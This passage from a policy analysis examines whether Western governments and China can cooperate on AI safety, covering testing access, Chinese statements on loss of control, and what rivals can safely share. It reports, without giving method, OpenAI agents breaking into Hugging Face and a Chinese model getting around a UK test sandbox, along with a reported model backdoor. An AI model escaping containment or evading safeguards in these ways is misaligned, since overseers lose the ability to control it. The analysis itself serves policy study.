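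| Approach to global rules | Mostly hostile under Trump | Seeks a G20 compact |
| Frontier models for testing | Made by American companies | Supplied voluntarily, mostly by American companies |

The last row limits everything else Britain might do. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that in April 2026 Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for testing. Five months later, Anthropic told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) noted that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

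Washington had reversed its request by mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute was soon testing the latest models again, including a version of Google's Gemini 4. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quoted Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, as saying that a country that depends on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The dispute lasted only a few weeks, but it showed Beijing that the White House could interrupt the work behind Britain's claim to expertise.

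### What can a middle power offer Beijing?

Britain cannot offer China relief from American chip controls or a say over what American laboratories build, which are the things China wants most. It also cannot pass on what its testers learn about unreleased American models, because the developers would stop supplying the models. Britain has no major AI developers, so it would rarely need a hotline to warn China that a British model had escaped. It could use one to report attacks on British systems, or to share what it finds when it tests Chinese models.

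Some Chinese experts think Britain has other strengths. After meeting Cooper in Shenzhen, Shaoshan Liu, who works at a robotics and AI institute there, wrote that Britain could contribute its experience in science, law and governance, while China has the factories, robots and engineering capacity. *China-UK cooperation vital in ensuring the AI era puts people first* leaves this fairly vague. A more practical offer would be help with test methods, which the institute already publishes, or an agreed form for incident reports.

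A middle power can also keep talking to China when Washington won't, as Britain did in 2025, and can give China a place in agreements that do not look American. Singer noted in 2024 that Chinese leaders repeatedly praised Bletchley, where Britain had included China over the objections of some of its own politicians. A G20 text similarly appeals to Beijing because China is a full member and can help write it.

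That attraction may be weaker now that China has founded WAICO and deals directly with Trump. But Beijing still has a reason to keep middle powers from siding with the United States. In August, after reports that Washington would warn partners against joining rival AI initiatives, a Chinese spokesman said every country should be free to choose whom it works with (Sajid, 2026, *China says nations free to choose AI models*). Burnham could use that interest to win Chinese support for his compact. He would then have to persuade Trump that the result was not a Chinese victory.

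## Should Western governments engage Chinese AI safety actors more closely?

Western governments have good reason to talk more with Chinese experts and officials about AI accidents, misuse and testing, provided they hold back details that would help a rival build or attack advanced models. Critics doubt that Beijing takes the dangers seriously, and they expect Chinese developers to gain more from contact than they give. Both concerns are partly justified, and they are strong objections to a deal in which each country limits its own models, but much weaker objections to an exchange of warnings.

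### Is Beijing's concern real?

Some of the best evidence that it is appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Eleven days later *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage in a shorter article.

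*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. The post also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

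Most of the essay is about other things, such as the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing wants monitoring, early warning and firm red lines, but does not ask anyone to slow down. To build trust, Qing would start with climate warnings, public health, disaster relief and public services, which are less sensitive for governments. Cooperation on these would do little about a danger to human survival. If Chinese negotiators followed this order, loss of control would come up late.

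A year earlier, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, had been less concerned, ranking loss of control as a medium-low priority. It considered the danger distant but didn't dismiss it, and it published the ranking before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. But CAICT also observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws and values, AI Safety in China reports. CAICT is further from the Party's leaders than *Qiushi* is but closer to the people who test models, so its priorities may better reflect what Chinese companies check.

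The reaction of China's foreign ministry to calls for a slowdown looks like evidence against its sincerity. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, published an essay arguing for "pacing", or deliberately slowing development of the most advanced models. Two days later the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. China Daily called similar appeals by three American executives a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

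Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) argue in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that Chinese officials were mainly objecting to what Amodei said about China. He had also asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead over the Communist Party. The timing supports this explanation, because Beijing had made no official statement when OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said in June and July that safety might require a slower pace.

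Sheehan and Zhuang found that Chinese technologists and policy experts were sceptical of Amodei's plan but did not reject it. Many doubted his motives or thought the plan unworkable. Some influential people said in conversation that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response. These remarks were private and the article does not name the speakers, so they show only that a foreign proposal might be considered, not that the government would agree to it.

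The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superhuman AI as a threat to humanity's survival, is more hopeful. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese leaders, diplomats and scientists. In 2023, for instance, China's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI added Xi's speech at the World AI Conference to the collection in July.

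The quotations are useful, but MIRI chose them because they were promising. The April memo does not include CAICT's ranking. MIRI also groups officials with scientists such as Zeng Yi, who told the Security Council that AI could cause human extinction but who cannot commit the government to anything. A reader could learn a good deal from the memo about what Chinese speakers are willing to say abroad, but very little about what Chinese developers have to do at home.

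The China Media Project draws the opposite conclusion, partly from tests of Chinese chatbots. Its researcher Alex Colville asked three of them, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two answered only that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. When asked about democratisation in Taiwan, Zhipu's model replied that there was no such thing. The China Media Project adds that ten of the 17 companies that signed China's safety commitments in December 2024 also contributed to the national chatbot standard, which puts political violations first in its list of risks. Colville therefore reads the commitments as part of a system that the Party leads for its own security. He also points out that some safety researchers count AI that helps authoritarian governments manipulate information as a catastrophic risk in itself.

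Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, accepts that censorship is central to Chinese AI rules. But in the Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan*, she describes a September 2026 report linked to the Cyberspace Administration that a reader could mistake for an American or European safety memo. The report covers attacks on power and health systems as well as a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, and recommends evaluating AI systems before release. Sacks thinks some Western commentators use the claim that China cares only about protecting the Party as an excuse to oppose new safeguards in the United States.

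The Chinese government can censor chatbots and also fear runaway agents, and the Party's interest in staying in power may be the most convincing reason to believe in its concern. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Party's rule, and that Chinese leaders probably expect such a system to come from an American rather than a Chinese laboratory. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote something similar in September, warning that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

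Chinese developers' behaviour is less reassuring. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites Concordia figures showing that only five of the country's ten leading developers published safety results with any model they released over the past year. In October 2025 Elmgren and colleagues wrote that none of the Chinese signatories to the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, but that compliance elsewhere was patchy too. Zhipu, one of the signatories, now wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports.

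Chinese experts' concern is real and has reached texts that the leadership controls, but it has not yet placed much of a burden on the industry. How much this matters depends on what a foreign government wants. A Chinese official who cares only about protecting the Party still has a reason to accept a warning about an escaped AI agent. A promise to hold back a powerful model would require more, because Beijing would have to keep it even when doing so meant a significant loss.

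### What can rivals share safely?

Even a sincere partner might use what it learns to build stronger models. Bucknall and colleagues, in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), argue that the risk varies with the subject. They ask whether joint research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to do harm. They judge two areas suitable, shared protocols and verification mechanisms (ways of checking that a developer is doing what it promised). Rivals have a particular reason to develop verification tools together, since neither would trust a tool that only the other could inspect.

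In *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Singer (2026) advises negotiators to compare broad approaches but withhold tactical details.

| Subject | Suitable for discussion | Better kept private |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | How to cover more models, behaviours and threats | Specific methods for making a model behave dangerously |
| Safeguards | General ways to detect and restrict harmful use | Techniques for getting around a safeguard |
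| Access | Broad criteria for deciding who may use a powerful model | Proprietary details of how developers build it |
| Escaped agents | Published lessons about monitoring | A model's unknown weaknesses |

American evaluators could safely discuss with Chinese testers why safeguards failed in the Hugging Face break-in, using the public report by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. Chinese attackers can already read the report, so they would gain little from the discussion. Chinese laboratories could use it to strengthen their test environments, which would make it less likely that a Chinese agent escapes into a Western company's systems. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a British AI Security Institute test environment.

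**A working method for defeating a model's biological safeguards is unsafe to share.** A Chinese developer could use the method to find and repair the same weakness in its own model. But anyone who obtained it could also use it to get help with a pathogen, and the American side could not check who had seen it. The method might also reveal what an unreleased model knows. The testers could instead tell their Chinese counterparts that a class of safeguard had failed, without explaining how to reproduce the failure.

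A hostile reader could act more easily on a working jailbreak, since they would need only a model to use it on. If they learned instead that a company had failed to monitor its agents, they would still have to find a way into a particular system.

Research on alignment, or making a model pursue the goals its developers intend, is harder to classify. The Center for American Progress wants both governments to declare that the latest work on alignment and control should be public. It also wants American laboratories to share some safety practices even if China publishes nothing in return, because Chinese developers might build them into open-weight models that people download worldwide. This is a good argument for sharing control techniques such as better monitoring, but a weaker one for sharing alignment research, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes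 it a better product too. Training on human feedback, which began partly as safety research, helped make chatbots commercially successful.

At first, more knowledge would probably flow to China than from it. Singer describes Chinese safety evaluations as improving but less mature than Western ones. He thinks both countries would still benefit, because a badly tested model is dangerous wherever it was built. Western defenders have also gained from Chinese work. Hugging Face used Z.ai's model to analyse the break-in because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the task.

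### Can talks coexist with rivalry?

Western governments have so far engaged with Chinese AI safety actors, though trade and security measures have damaged some kinds of contact more than others. Official meetings have been surprisingly hard to disrupt. Exchanges between researchers are easier to disrupt because scientists have less protection than ministers if a conversation causes trouble.

**Chip export controls** have affected the mood of the talks more than their timing. According to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*, US trade representative Jamieson Greer said export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI in New York. Even Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who wants tighter controls, says they would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety", as MacCarthy and Schonander note.

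Chinese writers link safety cooperation to technology restrictions. In *Qiushi*, Qing blames export controls and exclusive groups of countries for a loss of trust that has held back joint risk assessment and limits on military AI. In September, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua asked for no new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Washington nevertheless restricted remote access to advanced chips in November, three days before the Shenzhen summit. Beijing protested, but Xi still met Trump.

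At the same time, the alleged diversion of restricted Nvidia chips to China through Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, was causing a scandal in Washington. In Think Big Picture's *Chips, spies and a lame duck*, the podcast host Kaiser Kuo describes China's foreign ministry as disciplined in the run-up to Trump's arrival, denying allegations against Beijing but volunteering nothing. Both governments evidently wanted the summit enough to keep the chip dispute out of it. Officials may be less careful in meetings where no summit is at stake.

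**Trade listings** do more direct harm to safety research. BAAI's place on the Entity List already discourages American researchers from technical exchanges with it. They also have reason to avoid Zhipu, now Z.ai, one of the few Chinese companies to sign the Seoul commitments, because the Commerce Department added it to the list two months before BAAI.

Xiao, writing from the Chinese side, says that direct contact between researchers has become rarer and that people should not have to fear that joining a good-faith discussion will make later travel or academic exchanges harder. She suggests meeting online or in third countries. Singapore, which has already tested models with BAAI, is an obvious choice, but US law applies to Americans wherever they meet. The Commerce Department could help them with little effort by stating in writing which safety discussions it allows.

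**Distillation** has become the most bitter dispute. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The Business Times reports that Beijing called such accusations groundless and promised to retaliate if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies. But in talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Beijing can consistently deny the scale of the copying and defend the technique, but doing both does not help its credibility.

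The accusation did not stop He Lifeng and Bessent from discussing AI twelve days later, but it probably did more damage to the prospects for joint testing. To test a model properly, outsiders have to send it large numbers of questions and record its answers, and a company distilling the model does much the same. An American developer that suspects Chinese laboratories of copying its models is unlikely to give them that access.

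**Limits on access to American models** have prevented another form of cooperation. In April 2026 Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to let selected organisations use Mythos to repair their own software. MacCarthy and Schonander report that it grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. On 12 June the US government restricted foreign access to both Mythos and Fable, a version with stronger safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. By July the government had lifted the controls on Fable but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

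Chinese hospitals and banks therefore could not use Mythos to find their own weaknesses, although anyone who obtained a similar tool could use it to attack them. Paul Triolo calls Chinese access "politically radioactive" in Washington, and MacCarthy and Schonander would leave it off the agenda. Leaving it off is sensible, since a model that finds flaws for defenders also finds them for attackers. American officials could still give China the details of a flaw in widely used software without sharing the model that found it.

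Chinese organisations also distrust foreign models. Xiao writes that Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude at work after China's national vulnerability database reported what it described as a backdoor in the model.

### The Chinese case against Washington

Chinese critics mainly fear that "safety" will become another reason to hold China back. Around the start of September 2026, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, CCTV, published two conditions for the coming talks. It said Washington should distinguish "a genuine security threat" from ordinary technological competition, and should show that any rules bind American companies, beginning with an investigation of Anthropic and outside audits. According to the Center for American Progress, many observers took the post as a signal from the Chinese government.

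Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had made a similar point in May, warning against using AI security as "an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange, according to AI Safety in China. An essay published by Tsinghua CISS, the security centre where Xiao works, argues that even the terms Americans use serve their own interests. It says that talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley's products and presents American companies as both the source of danger and essential partners in controlling it.

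Chinese suspicion of containment has some basis. Amodei asked for stronger chip controls and a safety regime in the same essay, and Bessent has said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race. Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* accuses some people in Washington of using AI risk as a pretext for chip controls, but concludes that the two countries must cooperate. Chinese officials would probably not let a state newspaper publish that conclusion if they believed all safety talk was a trap.

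Some American writers share part of this criticism. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 to tell Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". Xiao also blames the idea of a race for making developers less careful. But the claim that there is a race may be true even if it suits AI companies, and China's leaders have their own ambitions to lead in AI.

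Chinese critics also ask why they should accept limits while American regulation is so weak. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has mostly met the broadcaster's second condition already. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. The think tank adds that Chinese open-weight models face fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones, because the Trump administration has exempted them from its unpublished framework for reviewing new models.

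This reply is too generous to Washington. A state investigation does not create a national safety rule, the audits are more than a year away, and nobody abroad can check a framework that the government keeps secret. But Beijing's demand is also uneven. It wants outside audits of Anthropic but has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure that CNA notes Anthropic has advocated.

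Another complaint is that the United States uses talks to gain an advantage. American officials have accused China of the same since the Geneva meeting. Xiao writes that Washington wants to discuss shared risks while it treats Chinese frontier AI as a strategic threat and keeps adding restrictions. Unusually, she also criticises Beijing. She says China has long called for substantive technical talks but had not publicly set out its own agenda for the new dialogue, and so let the United States shape much of it.

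Her criticism of Beijing may be more useful than her criticism of Washington. Chinese negotiators cannot make the United States stop competing, but they could present a written list of technical proposals. American officials would then have to respond to them, and outsiders could see which government was avoiding the subject.

### A narrow agenda, loss of control, a treaty or competition

A narrow agenda has the most support. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want specialists to exchange methods for dealing with cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable models. They follow Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, in which each government adopts safeguards because it finds them useful, not in return for concessions. Such an exchange can survive a breakdown in trust because neither side has given up anything it could demand back.

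Xiao would start with misuse by criminals and terrorists, but goes further than Brookings. She suggests that the governments identify types of critical infrastructure that deserve protection and consider voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that both find unacceptable. She also proposes talks on wider social risks, such as those to children and jobs. She thinks these may be the least politically sensitive subjects, and so the easiest place for the two governments to show goodwill.

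With a narrow agenda, officials may spend years comparing tests for models that nobody uses any more. Singer warns that governments that discuss only what they can agree on today could end up with obsolete policies. He would also start small, but invest in verification tools so that the two sides could make more demanding promises later.

The Center for American Progress recommended that the September talks begin with loss of control. The US would give a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack, then ask directly whether China would consider pacing. The Center quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thinks that honestly showing China what American researchers observe is "a huge way" to influence it.

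The think tank hoped for five results. Washington and Beijing have since agreed in principle on one, the incident channel, and have promised further talks, though not a working group on pacing. They have not defined a "genuine security threat", committed to publishing alignment research or issued a presidential statement on loss of control. The *Qiushi* essay, published two months later, makes such a statement slightly more plausible. The political obstacle is mutual distrust. Bessent says the United States cannot pause because the Chinese won't, while many Chinese experts doubt that Americans who call for a slowdown mean it. A briefing would be an easy way to start because it does not require either side to trust the other's intentions.

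MIRI believes superhuman AI could kill everyone, in which case exchanging best practices would not be enough. Its researchers have proposed **a binding treaty**, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of AI training runs and ban research towards superintelligence until developers know how to make it safe. Inspectors would track advanced chips to check compliance.

The practical objections are serious. Singer notes that the two governments do not yet agree on which AI risks are the gravest, let alone how to manage them. Chips are easier to count than algorithms, but the allegations about Megaspeed suggest that the United States struggles to track even the chips it has banned from China. None of the statements in MIRI's memo commits Beijing to letting foreigners inspect a Chinese data centre. McGuire proposes a middle course between a treaty and a technical exchange,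 with safety agreements that would constrain Chinese development and modestly limit American capabilities. Beijing would probably consider those terms lopsided.

Amodei is the most thoughtful advocate of **competition first**. He wants to slow AI development, but argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. He would therefore make the lead as large as possible through chip controls and action against distillation. This plan is attractive because it does not depend on Chinese goodwill.

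In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Evaluations had consistently put Chinese models behind American ones for a year, yet Americans kept describing China as about to catch up. She argues that without a number, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent reason not to slow down. A lead also doesn't protect against the leader's own mistakes. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI, one of the companies whose lead this policy would protect.

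Competition and limited cooperation are compatible, as McGuire's support for both suggests. Even a government that prioritises keeping its lead can brief China on an accident that is already public, and it loses little by answering questions about how to contain agents during tests. Pacing and a treaty would require much more, including a way to check a rival's data centres without exposing its secrets. Governments that want either option later would have to start developing tools for such checks with Chinese researchers now, while the two sides still disagree about whether to use them.
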